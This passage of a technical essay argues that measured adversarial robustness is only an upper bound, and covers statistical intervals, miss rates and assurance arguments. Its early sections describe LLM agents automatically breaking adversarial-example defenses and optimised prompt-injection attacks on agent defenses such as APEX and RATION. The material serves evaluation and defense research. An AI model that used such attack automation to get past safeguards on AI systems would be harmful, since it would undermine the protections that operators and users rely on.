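| Make a one-step gradient attack work | 13 |
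| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

Twenty-nine of the 51 attempts ended before the agent had attacked anything, 20 of them at the first step. Later failures were more like those of human testers. In one case, a component had no gradient, and the agent substituted an invented one that was useless for finding adversarial examples. When a defense had obfuscated gradients and the many-step attack stalled, the agent never found the right fix. Finding that fix requires more expertise than any other part of the work.

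The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), added stronger agents. The table combines both versions:

| Agent | Teaching code | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did about equally well on the teaching code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research implementations. A test using only teaching code would not have shown most of the progress between the two models.

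The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 37% figure dates from July 2025, and current agents would very likely do better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised new algorithms for attacking language models, and that these outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

A score of 100% may be impossible, because some of the defenses may be robust. Mądry's network, for example, had 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack. Half the clean accuracy is 43.57%, so AutoAttack would narrowly fail to break the network by this criterion. No attack could break a network whose true robust accuracy is above the threshold. The benchmark is also limited because published attacks on some of the defenses may have been in the models' training data, although giving an agent the attack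 paper did not help it much. Carlini and colleagues also simplified some defenses or chose their settings imperfectly, and they warn against treating a successful attack as a definitive break of the original defense.

The 2020 claim has two parts. The first, that no fixed procedure works on every defense, still looks right, and none of these results is evidence against it. The second, that a person has to do the tuning, is already partly false, since agents tuned attacks to about a third of the research implementations in 2025. The searches by Nasr and colleagues were only partly automatic, because people chose the method for each defense and, for reinforcement learning, wrote a separate scoring function.

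### What cheaper adaptation would change

An attempt to break one AutoAdvExBench defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. At those prices, a designer could try an adaptive attack after every change to a defense, and a reviewer could repeat it, which would lower measured robustness. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* found that coding assistants that read a defense's code raised attack success rates by up to 50–60% on three defenses, including Data Sentinel and MELON.

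Designers of defenses have begun to use these methods, sometimes with few attempts per case. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for agents, uses a language model to optimize attacks separately against each defense it compares, but limits one of the attacks to five attempts per case. In the AgentDojo tests by Nasr and colleagues, the median successful search took at least 13 queries in every setting, so a limit of five would have missed at least half of the successes. The attacks in the two papers differ, but five attempts seems too few to support a claim of robustness.

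*RATION* (2026), another defense for agents, allowed up to 200 runs per task. Its designers tailored one attack by hand, without feedback, and it did worse than the benchmark's generic attack, so knowing the defense does not guarantee a strong attack. They optimized attacks only against their own defense and acknowledge that the figures for its rivals "may underestimate the vulnerability". This one-sided error tilts the comparison against their own system.

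If attacks became easier to build, old figures would also go out of date faster. A robust accuracy measured in 2024 remains a valid upper bound for the same model and threat model, but a 2026 agent might lower it in an afternoon. Designers could also tune their defenses to one agent, as they can to AutoAttack, and Nasr and colleagues warn against making robustness to automated attacks the goal.

Like PGD's failure, an agent's failure to break a defense doesn't prove that the defense is robust, and it can have causes unrelated to robustness. None of the agents in the first version of AutoAdvExBench broke any of the 16 defenses written in TensorFlow 1, an old version of a machine-learning library. They kept calling functions that don't exist in that version and spent most of their time on the resulting errors.

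## Why a sampling interval cannot contain this error

Researchers often publish robust accuracy with a confidence interval, because they attack a sample of images and another sample would give a slightly different result. The interval accounts only for that variation. If the attack misses adversarial examples, testing more images narrows the interval around a figure that is still too high.

### How the miss rate produces the gap

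Let $R$ be true robust accuracy, $R_A$ the accuracy left after attack $A$, and $m$ the attack's miss rate. An image can survive the attack because it is robust, which is true of a share $R$ of the images. It can also survive because it is breakable and the attack missed it, which is true of a share $m$ of the remaining $1-R$. So

$$R_A=R+m(1-R)$$

and the attack gap is $m(1-R)$. If a model has no robustness at all, $R_A=m$, and the evaluation measures only how often the attack fails.

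The test records one fact about each image, whether it survived. If the images are a random sample, the number of survivors follows a binomial distribution with probability $R_A$, and $R$ and $m$ affect it only through that one number. Very different pairs can therefore produce the same data:

| True robust accuracy | Miss rate | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0% | 55% |
| 50% | 10% | 55% |
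| 40% | 25% | 55% |
| 10% | 50% | 55% |
| 0% | 55% | 55% |

Testing more images can't distinguish these rows, and neither can bootstrapping the same results. The results show that the miss rate is at most 55%, since $R$ can't be negative, but they can't narrow it further. Only other evidence, such as a proof of robustness or a stronger attack, can separate the rows.

### More images and a worse interval

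Take the third row, where $R=0.40$ and $m=0.25$. The standard 95% interval is

$$\hat R_A\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat R_A(1-\hat R_A)}{n}}$$

where $\hat R_A$ is the share of the $n$ test images that survived. The next table follows from this formula and the binomial distribution, not from an experiment. The middle column gives the interval when exactly 55% of the images survive, and the last column gives the chance that the interval from a random sample contains the true 40%.

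| Images | 95% interval | Chance of containing 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.2% to 64.8% | 13% |
| 300 | 49.4% to 60.6% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 51.9% to 58.1% | less than one in a trillion |
| 10,000 | 54.0% to 56.0% | effectively zero |

The statistics are correct in every row, because the interval contains $R_A$ about 95% of the time. The mistake is to read it as an interval for $R$. A larger test set narrows the interval in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ but does not change the 15-point gap between $R_A$ and $R$, so readers who make this mistake become more confident in a wrong value.

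Much smaller gaps matter too. AutoAttack lowered published robust accuracies by a median of 3.9 points, equal to half the width of the interval at about 625 images. On the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, a one-point gap makes the interval miss the true value more than half the time.

### A defense that scored 90.8% and 18.2%

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) measured a far larger gap than the one in this example. They placed a small denoising network in front of an image classifier, froze the classifier's weights, and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples, very gently and for at most one pass through the data. The trained denoiser returned almost the same image it received, so accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

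They also combined three such models into a randomized ensemble, which picks one of the three at random every time it classifies an image or computes a gradient. The results for one type of network on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255, show what each part does:

| Model | PGD | Square Attack | Attack that bypasses the denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 0% | 1% | not needed |
| Classifier with denoiser | 88% | 1% | 0% |
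| Random ensemble, no denoisers | 2% | 76% | not needed |
| Random ensemble with denoisers | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The denoiser makes the gradient useless, but Square Attack uses no gradients and still breaks the single model. Randomization leaves gradient attacks effective but hinders Square Attack, because the two scores that Square Attack compares at each step may come from different networks. With both parts in place, neither kind of attack works well.

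The masking is hard to spot because the denoiser has no rounding step or other component that should harm gradients. It also has a shortcut connection from input to output, which designers normally add to help gradients flow. When Boytsov and colleagues inspected the gradients of a larger model, none were infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% of the entries were small. They identify gradient masking but don't explain what caused it. One plausible cause is that the denoiser could do little to make a frozen classifier robust, so training lowered the loss by making the gradients less useful to the attack.

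The highest accuracy under AutoAttack came from an ensemble whose classifiers had already received some adversarial training, at ε = 2/255. Its accuracy on 500 images was 90.8 ± 2.5% under AutoAttack's version for randomized models, with Square Attack added. Because the denoiser barely changes its input, Boytsov and colleagues then built adversarial examples against the classifiers alone and gave them to the full ensemble. Its accuracy fell to 18.2 ± 3.6%.

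The paper labels both as 99% intervals, although their widths are closer to those of 95% intervals for 500 images. A true 99% interval around the first figure would be about ±3.3 points, which makes no practical difference when the two results are 72.6 points apart. Since true robust accuracy is at most about 18.2%, the formula above implies that AutoAttack missed at least 89% of the breakable images in this sample.

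RobustBench doesn't accept randomized models, but anyone can run AutoAttack on one. The software prints a warning that is easy to overlook and suggests the version for randomized models, which contains only gradient attacks. Boytsov and colleagues had run AutoAttack on a randomized defense without knowing that the attack could fail.

### Random seeds, restarts and zero gradients

A tester might hope to estimate the attack's error by running it several times from different random starting points and reporting the spread. Let $p_j$ be the chance that one run breaks breakable image $j$. If the runs are independent, then

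$$\text{variance of }R_A\text{ between runs}=\frac1{n^2}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

$$\text{expected gap after pooling }k\text{ runs}=\frac1n\sum_j(1-p_j)^k$$

The spread between runs comes only from images that the attack sometimes breaks. An image that the attack can never break has $p_j=0$, so it adds nothing to the variance, but it adds the maximum possible amount to the gap, however many runs the tester pools.

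Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 images are breakable. The attack always breaks 4,400 of them, breaks 200 half the time, and never breaks the other 1,400. Its average result is 55%, as before. The standard deviation between runs is only 0.07 points, and pooling ten runs lowers the result to 54.0%, which is still 14 points above the true robust accuracy of 40%. Agreement between restarts shows only that the attack is repeatable, and a repeatable attack can still miss the same breakable images every time.

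Published spreads sometimes measure even less. Croce and Hein reported standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.85 points for the randomized defenses in their study, whose robust accuracies were 6 to 38 points below the designers' figures. They calculated these standard deviations by classifying the same altered images five times, so the spread reflects randomness in the defense but not variation between attack runs. For ME-Net without adversarial training, they measured 18.2% robust accuracy with AutoAttack and a standard deviation of 0.82 points. The hand-built attack reduced accuracy to 15%, which is about four standard deviations lower if both groups tested the same network.

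In the extreme case, the gradient is exactly zero. PGD started from the original image then never moves, so every run returns that image and the variance between runs is zero. With random starts, PGD stays at each starting point, and its results vary only if some of those points happen to be adversarial. A report of "55.0 ± 0.0%" could therefore come from a very reliable attack or from one that never moved from its starting point.

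More elaborate statistics, such as the CLEVER score, have the same weakness if they use the same gradients. CLEVER is meant only for models whose output never jumps, and the rounding step in Goodfellow's counterexample makes the output jump. But he showed that replacing each jump with a very steep ramp satisfies CLEVER's condition, and that making the ramps narrow enough makes the chance of sampling one as small as desired. CLEVER then gives a high score with no warning of a problem.

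### Overlap between attacks

One could also run two attacks and estimate the number of missed images from how much their successes overlap. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch and see how many are already marked.

Suppose attack A breaks 300 images and attack B breaks 280, of which 270 are the same. Together they have broken 300 + 280 − 270 = 310 images. Attack B found 270 of A's 300, or 90%. If B finds 90% of all breakable images, its 280 successes imply a total of

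$$\frac{300\times280}{270}\approx311$$

The two attacks would then have missed only one image between them. But this assumes that A and B succeed independently on each image, and two attacks that follow similar gradients tend to fail on the same images. If the test set also contained 290 breakable images that neither attack could break, the counts would still be 300, 280 and 270. The true total would be about 600, but the estimate would still be 311, because the method in effect counts only the images that these two attacks can break.

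This limitation is well known in statistics. Das, Kennedy and Jewell (2021), in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*, state that without further assumptions the observed lists are "completely uninformative" about the share of the population that appears on at least one list. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, write that models can fit the observed overlaps identically and still give arbitrarily different population totals. They recommend producing no estimate if nobody can justify an assumption about the unseen cases.

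The estimate can also be too high. Das and colleagues give an example with two equally populous regions. List 1 contains 90% of the people in the first region and 10% of those in the second, and list 2 has the reverse. Together the lists include 91% of the population, but only 9% of people are on both, so the simple formula gives about 2.8 times the true total. Two attacks that work best on different kinds of image could produce the same error, and the estimate might even exceed the size of the test set. More generally, *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that ignoring differences in how easy units are to capture can bias the estimated total in arbitrary ways.

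Das and colleagues reduce the problem by assuming independence only among people with the same measured characteristics. A tester could likewise group images by the model's confidence and estimate each group separately. This corrects for differences that the groups capture, but a group in which both attacks fail on every image has no overlap to estimate from.

With a third attack, a tester can estimate some of the dependence between pairs of attacks. The usual model then assumes no further interaction among all three. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues point out that this assumption can't be tested from the data, because it concerns the cases that no list contains. The assumption would be especially hard to defend for three gradient attacks, since the same masked gradient can make all of them fail.

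### Choosing the defense with the best score

Picking the defense with the highest measured robust accuracy rewards attack failure as well as robustness, as does tuning a single defense to AutoAttack. In ordinary machine learning, a model's loss on fresh test data is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with adversarial evaluation, where models may optimize the measured risk instead of the true risk.

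Suppose that true robust accuracy varies between defenses with a standard deviation of 3 points and the attack gap with a standard deviation of 6, independently and roughly normally. Then, in expectation, only $3^2/(3^2+6^2)=20\%$ of a defense's measured lead over the average is real, so a defense that scores 10 points above average would be 2 points more robust than average.

Published results show a similar pattern. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255. These are the five with the highest published robust accuracies:

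| Defense | Published | AutoAttack | Rank under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.45% | 17th |
| Bilateral adversarial training, first network | 66.9% | 26.93% | 22nd |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled data | 62.5% | 59.53% | 1st |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 16th |
| Bilateral adversarial training, second network | 58.6% | 29.35% | 21st |

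Four of these five models lost more than 20 points, compared with three of the other 20. The model with the highest published robust accuracy ranked 17th under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack can be misled in the same way. Boytsov and colleagues built three versions of their ensemble, with classifiers adversarially trained at different strengths:

| ε in training | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
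| 2/255 | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The adaptive attack reverses the order. Its figures are also only upper bounds, so they don't prove that the bottom version is the most robust, but they show that a designer who chose using AutoAttack would have picked a version that is at most about 18% robust. Testing that version on more images with AutoAttack would not correct the mistake, but testing it with a different attack might, particularly one that nobody had used to make the choice.

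### Robust accuracy as a range

Economists call a quantity partially identified if the data and the assumptions they accept confine it to a range that more data of the same kind can't reduce to a single value. Charles Manski developed much of this approach. Applied to robust accuracy, it means reporting the range of values of $R$ that the evidence allows, instead of treating $R_A$ as an estimate of $R$.

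Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, dealt with a similar one-sided error. They trusted positive test results, because false positives were very unlikely, but many people with negative results might still be infected. They assumed that between 10% and 40% of the people who tested negative were infected and carried both limits through the calculation. If successful attacks are treated like positive results and failed attacks like negative ones, the same assumption would turn a measured robust accuracy of 55% into a range from 33% to 49.5%, though there is no reason to expect attacks to miss as often as nasal swabs do.

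Their ranges were very wide. In New York, for example, the share of people infected by April 6, 2020 could have been anywhere from 0.8% to 64.5%, mainly because so few had taken a test. A robustness evaluation attacks every image in its sample, so its range is wide only if many images are neither successfully attacked nor proved robust.

*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) instead puts limits on a test's sensitivity, the share of infected people it detects. One can do this without indirectly assuming anything about how common the infection is. The counterpart for an attack is $1-m$. If the miss rate is at most $M$, then

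$$\frac{R_A-M}{1-M}\;\le\;R\;\le\;R_A$$

With $R_A=0.55$ and $M=0.25$, the range is 40% to 55%. But $M$ still has to be justified by evidence other than the attack's own results.

Certified accuracy provides a lower limit without any assumption about $m$. For the MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues trained for provable robustness, proofs cover 93.32% of the 10,000 test images, and the network still classified 93.96% correctly under AutoAttack. So 9,332 images are certainly robust, 604 are certainly not, and the other 64 could be either. Robust accuracy on these images therefore lies between 93.32%, if all 64 can be broken, and 93.96%, if none can.

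This has the same form as the main example in Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, an average with some values missing. Their method adds an allowance for sampling outside each end of the range. With $C$ for certified accuracy, the 95% interval for true robust accuracy on new images from the same source is

$$\left[\,C-1.645\sqrt{\frac{C(1-C)}{n}}\,,\;\;R_A+1.645\sqrt{\frac{R_A(1-R_A)}{n}}\,\right]$$

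For Zhang and colleagues' network, this formula gives 92.9% to 94.4%. The multiplier is 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96 because the true value can't be close to both ends of the range at once. If it is near the upper end, a sampling error at the lower end is very unlikely to exclude it, so the whole 5% risk can go to one end. For a tester who wants the interval to contain the entire range with 95% probability, the multiplier is 1.96, which gives 92.8% to 94.4%.

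On 10,000 images, the standard interval around this network's published robust accuracy of 96.38% would be 96.0% to 96.7%, entirely above the combined interval.

If the two ends nearly coincide, the true value can be close to both, and the probability that the interval contains it falls towards 90%. Imbens and Manski correct for this by replacing 1.645 with the number $c$ that solves

$$\Phi\!\left(c+\frac{R_A-C}{s}\right)-\Phi(-c)=0.95$$

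where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s$ is the larger of the two standard errors. The solution moves from 1.645 to 1.96 as the range shrinks to a point. For the MNIST network, the range is about 2.6 standard errors wide, and the correction changes the multiplier only in the fourth decimal place.

In *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, Stoye (2007) found that the general version of this result depends on an unstated assumption about how precisely the width of the range can be estimated from the data. This objection matters less here, because Imbens and Manski check their conditions for missing data, and an image that is neither proved robust nor broken is a missing value. *Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026) describes Imbens and Manski's interval as a standard tool for a single number and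 extends it to whole functions, which might suit a curve of robust accuracy against ε.

The combined interval still relies on correct proofs and on test images that resemble those the model will be used on. It is also wide when certified accuracy is low or missing. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench in April 2026 had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and no certificate, so its interval runs from 0% to 74.4%. With unlimited test images, the interval would still run from 0% to 73.7%.

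### A prior on the miss rate

Few people believe that the top RobustBench model has a true robust accuracy near zero. A tester can express that judgment with a prior, a probability distribution for $m$ based on how much earlier attacks missed. Each possible value of $m$ then gives a value of $R$:

$$R=\frac{R_A-m}{1-m}$$

Croce and Hein's results on the same 25 CIFAR-10 models give a lower limit on the share of breakable images that the designers' attacks missed. Any image that AutoAttack broke and the designers' attack missed was breakable, so the miss rate is at least the published robust accuracy minus AutoAttack's, divided by the share of images AutoAttack broke. This limit is below 10% for 16 of the models and between 15% and 55% for the other nine. The median is 8.0%, and a quarter of the models are at or above 31.4%.

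If a new defense's designers measure a robust accuracy of 55%, the true value would be 51.1% at the median miss rate, 34.4% at a miss rate of 31.4%, and 0.7% at 54.7%, the highest of the 25 miss rates. The distribution has a long tail towards low robustness, so a single average correction would be too large for most models and far too small for the rest.

More test images would not shrink this spread. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) shows that as the data grow, they identify the range of possible values, but the prior alone determines the probabilities within that range. Two testers with different priors on $m$ would therefore still disagree about $R$ however many images they attacked. They should at least publish their priors and show how the answer changes under other priors.

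The main objection is that neither the 25 models nor the defenses in the hand-built studies are a random sample, so a new defense's miss rate could be higher or lower than theirs. The calculated miss rates are also lower limits, since AutoAttack misses images too.

A prior also has to match the attack. These miss rates come from designers' own tests from around 2018 to 2020. They would be much too high for AutoAttack on a plain adversarially trained network, where later attacks lowered the result by about 0.1 points on average, and much too low for AutoAttack on the denoising ensemble, where the miss rate was at least 89%. Before using such a prior, a tester has to decide which past defenses the new one resembles, and that decision can matter more than all the test data.

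The miss rate also varies with robustness. Among the 15 models that did best under AutoAttack, only one had a calculated miss rate above 10%, compared with eight of the other ten. Publication bias is probably part of the reason, since a weak defense looks worth publishing only if the test is weak too. A prior that ignores this relationship will tend to overestimate the robustness of weak defenses.

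## How to state robust accuracy in an assurance argument

An assurance argument gives reasons to believe that a system meets a requirement, such as one for safety or security. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects the two. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) defines an assurance case as a structured hierarchy of claims. Because the claim of one argument can support the next, an overstated robust accuracy can lead to wrong conclusions about a whole product.

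The reasoning in an assurance argument is usually inductive, as *CoDefeater* (2024) points out, so the evidence supports the claim without making it certain. Engineers therefore look for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might fail. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons why the evidence doesn't justify the claim. Adversarial examples can rebut a claim of robustness. A weak attack undercuts the claim, because the model may be robust but the test gives little reason to think so.

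### Wording the claim

Suppose a tester runs AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, which still labels 550 of 1,000 test images correctly. The attack showed that the model fails on 450 images, but not that it is robust on the other 550. The result therefore doesn't support the claim "The model is 55% robust", which also omits the threat model.

The evidence does support a longer statement:

> On 1 December 2026, the standard version of AutoAttack caused model version 2.3 to misclassify 450 of 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images. The attack had full access to the model's weights and changed no pixel value by more than 8/255. It ran once with default settings and took six hours on one graphics processor. True robust accuracy on these images is at most 55.0%.

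The words "at most" give the direction of the bound, which readers otherwise tend to get wrong. The model version matters because the bound applies to one set of weights, and readers can tell from the date which attacks came too late for the tester to use. Computing time is only part of the effort, so if somebody also spent two weeks on adaptive attacks that failed, the statement should include that time and what they tried.

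### A worked argument and its main defeater

A requirement normally asks for "at least", and an attack only gives "at most". Suppose the requirement is 50% accuracy under attack. If that means accuracy under this particular run of AutoAttack, the model has met it, since 55% of the images survived. But the people who wrote the requirement presumably care about attacks that haven't happened yet, so the argument has to be more ambitious:

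- **Claim.** The model labels at least 500 of the 1,000 test images correctly under every change of up to 8/255.
- **Evidence.** 550 of the images survived AutoAttack.
- **Reasoning.** AutoAttack usually finds an adversarial example if one exists, so nearly all the survivors are robust.
- **Defeater.** AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for more than 50 of the survivors.

Fifty images are 9% of the survivors. If 500 images are robust and 500 are breakable, the claim holds only if the attack missed at most 50 of the breakable images, a miss rate of 10%. Nine of the 25 designers' evaluations that Croce and Hein checked had missed at least 15% of the breakable images, enough to defeat this argument. How serious this defeater is depends mainly on whether the new model is a plain adversarially trained network, because AutoAttack has a much better record on those.

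The tester can respond to it in several ways:

| Response | Effect on the defeater | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of robustness for at least 500 images | Closes it | Errors in the verifier |
| Proofs for fewer than 500 images | Weakens it | Survivors without a proof |
| The attack passes a planted-example test | Weakens it | Real adversarial examples that are harder to find than planted ones |
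| An independent adaptive attack breaks few or no survivors | Weakens it | Examples that both attacks missed |
| A narrower claim about one named attack procedure | Closes it | Whether real attackers use another procedure |
| A narrower claim about attackers with a stated budget | Weakens it | Better ways to spend the same budget |

With 500 certificates, the tester no longer needs the attack result to support the claim. A claim about new images from the same source needs about 526, to allow for sampling. But the earlier CIFAR-10 proofs covered only 22% to 26% of images at this ε, so the tester probably can't reach a 50% threshold this way. Certifying fewer images still helps. If proofs cover 300 images, the claim is false only if the attack was wrong about more than 50 of the other 250 survivors, which is over a fifth of them.

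If the attack fails a planted-example test, such as the binarization test, the claim loses its support, but passing can't show that the attack's miss rate is below 10%.

An independent adaptive attack can refute the claim by breaking 51 of the surviving examples. If it breaks 20, the claim is not refuted, but the upper bound falls to 53% and breaking 31 more would refute it. If it breaks none, how much that supports the claim depends on how much its search differs from the earlier one.

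Of the claims in the last two rows of the table, only the one about a fixed procedure closes the defeater. "The model keeps at least 50% accuracy against standard AutoAttack" is true whatever AutoAttack missed. One failed attack of 5,000 queries doesn't establish that "the model keeps at least 50% accuracy against anyone with 5,000 queries", since somebody else might choose the queries better. The fixed-procedure claim is narrow, so anyone who relies on it needs a separate argument that real attackers will do nothing more effective.

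Each response adds new claims to the argument, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes about defeaters in general, and these claims have defeaters of their own. For example, a certificate requires the claim that the verifier analyzed the same network that the company deployed.

If the tester decides to dismiss a defeater, the reasons should stay on record. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written entry for each one, with its rationale, the assumptions behind it and its severity, so that reviewers can reopen it if an assumption stops being true. For this argument, an entry might read:

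- **Rationale.** Designers' attacks have often missed more than 10% of breakable images.
- **Severity.** 51 missed examples make the claim false.
- **Reason for dismissal.** AutoAttack has a good record on networks of this type.
- **Assumption.** The model has no component beyond ordinary adversarial training.

If the designers later add a purifier, the assumption fails and a reviewer knows what to recheck. *Defeater Cards* also warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence measures to create an illusion of rigor. A claim such as "We are 95% confident that the attack missed nothing" would need its own evidence about the miss rate.

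### Can a failed attack support a claim?

The strict position is that an attack can refute a robustness claim but can never support one. Much of the case for it comes from Zimmermann and colleagues, who argue that the null hypothesis should be that a defense is not robust, because an evaluation tries to show that a successful attack is impossible. Failing to find one doesn't establish that, and the history of published defenses suggests that the distinction matters in practice. For example, Boytsov and colleagues' denoising ensemble looked very robust under AutoAttack until they ran an adaptive attack.

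Another argument for the strict position is that security differs from ordinary reliability. If a machine fails at random, a test that covers 90% of the failures removes most of the risk. But an attacker can deliberately look for the other 10%, and once one attacker finds a method that works, others can copy it. Counting failed attacks in a defense's favor also gives its designers a reason to run weak ones.

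The other position treats a failed attack as graded evidence, provided that the attacker's resources are limited and the test was at least as strong as the attack it stands in for. In the borderline case above, 500 images are robust and 500 are breakable, and the attack misses 50 of the breakable ones. A randomly chosen image has a 50% chance of being breakable before the attack and a 9% chance if it survives, so the tester seems to have learned something about that image. Evidence built up in this way for Mądry's network, as later attacks lowered its measured accuracy by only a few points.

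Companies also have to defend against real attackers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimization. A defense that resists a well-equipped tester may be good enough against such attackers. But cropping an image usually changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, so these attackers were outside the threat model in which researchers normally test, even though they were technically weaker than PGD.

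A mathematical result has made the argument for limited attackers more prominent. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns truths that a formal system cannot prove, to show that no finite set of guardrails on an AI system resists every adversarial prompt. In NIST's June 2026 announcement of the proof, he concludes that companies should keep testing and updating until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", and should plan to recover quickly when an attack succeeds anyway. The theorem is about language, where possible inputs are unlimited. It does not rule out robustness for an image classifier within a fixed ε-ball, where exact verifiers have proved robustness for some images.

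The dispute is mostly about whether anyone can show that a test was at least as strong as the real attack. Computing time is a poor measure of an attack's strength. When Mahmood and colleagues attacked ballot classifiers, changing only PGD's loss function sometimes turned an attack that often failed into one that always succeeded. An attacker with the better loss would have won easily with a tenth of the tester's computing time. A test is therefore at least as strong as the real attack only if the tester also knew as much about the model and tried as many kinds of search. That is hard to establish when the model's weights are public and anybody can work on them for years.

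The argument is easier to make when the operator controls access. If a service returns only labels and blocks an account after 100 queries, the operator can give independent testers the scores, the weights and 100,000 queries. If the testers' attacks fail, that is fairly good evidence that outsiders without those advantages would fail too, as long as the operator can stop attackers from opening thousands of accounts. For public weights, the strict position seems the safer basis for a claim, except perhaps for plain adversarially trained networks, which many people have already attacked.

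### What official texts ask for

In the 2025 edition of its taxonomy of attacks, NIST writes that the field has a history of designers testing defenses against weak attacks and others later breaking them, and that mitigations "need to be evaluated against strong adaptive attacks". It also lists adversarial training among the defenses that have "proven to be resilient". Adversarial training comes with no proof of robustness, so this judgment relies on years of failed attacks, which is in effect the graded position.

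The next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), is a draft that NIST published on November 9, 2026. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST's bulletin (2026), the focus is now on attacks against agents. The taxonomy gives testers a shared vocabulary for stating a threat model, but they can't use it to determine how much a failed attack proves.

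ISO/IEC 24029, the international standards series on the robustness of neural networks, addresses measurement more directly. Part 1, a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021), warns that tests are unlikely to vary the inputs enough "to provide any guarantees on system performance". Part 2 (ISO, 2023) distinguishes demonstrating robustness, for which statistics can be enough, from proving it, which requires formal analysis. A formal method returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, while an attack can return only the last two. A report of robust accuracy in effect counts the inconclusive results as successes for the model.

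Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. ISO (2025) proposes measuring adversarial robustness by the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum change to the input, and lists PGD and the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, among the suitable methods. The clause should warn that an attack can miss adversarial examples, but it does not. The ImageNet network that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2017 had learned to resist a one-step attack without becoming robust. In the draft's perturbation tests, testers set a threshold in advance and count the system as robust if the failure rate is below it. If they apply the same rule to attacks, almost any model will pass when the attack is weak enough.

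The draft is more careful elsewhere. It calls statistical estimates of the probability of failure "not sound", meaning that they give no guarantee, although they can provide counterexamples. It also includes a method that, like CLEVER, estimates the smallest harmful change from the network's local steepness, and recommends it only for comparing models. Goodfellow's counterexample to CLEVER shows that even such comparisons are risky. ISO lists the draft as under development, with voting closed, so the text may still change.

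In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists adversarial examples among the threats to address where appropriate. It doesn't set a minimum robust accuracy or specify which attack to test with. The article doesn't apply to these systems yet. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, an amendment postponed the start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk systems embedded in products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Providers and standards bodies can use the time before these dates to decide what evidence of robustness is sufficient, and they should not accept a percentage under PGD on its own.

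### When to measure again

The upper bound of 55% doesn't expire, but an argument that robust accuracy is at least 50% can weaken even if nobody touches the model, because it depends on how good the attack was. A tester should measure again in these cases:

- The weights, the preprocessing or the arithmetic changes. The ISO draft specifically mentions moving a network to new hardware, which can alter its numerical precision.
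- The inputs change, so that the old test images no longer represent them.
- The attacker gains access or resources, for instance because the weights leak. A claim limited to black-box attackers then no longer covers the threat.
- Someone publishes a stronger attack on a similar model, or a new tool makes adaptive attacks much cheaper.

Regular tests are also necessary because attackers don't disclose everything they discover. ISO leaves the interval between tests to the risk assessment, with more frequent tests for high-risk uses. If a network keeps learning in operation, the draft requires tests on both the old and the new data.

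The draft requires the tester to reproduce the original verification and validation for a formal re-evaluation. That makes the two results comparable, but an attack that missed some adversarial examples the first time will probably miss them again. The tester should therefore run the old attack for comparison and at least one newer attack for the bound. After a change to the model, it is worth trying the saved adversarial examples first, which takes one pass through the network for each image. Each one that still works lowers the new upper bound. If they all fail, the tester still needs a fresh attack, because adversarial examples made for one version often fail on another that is no more robust.
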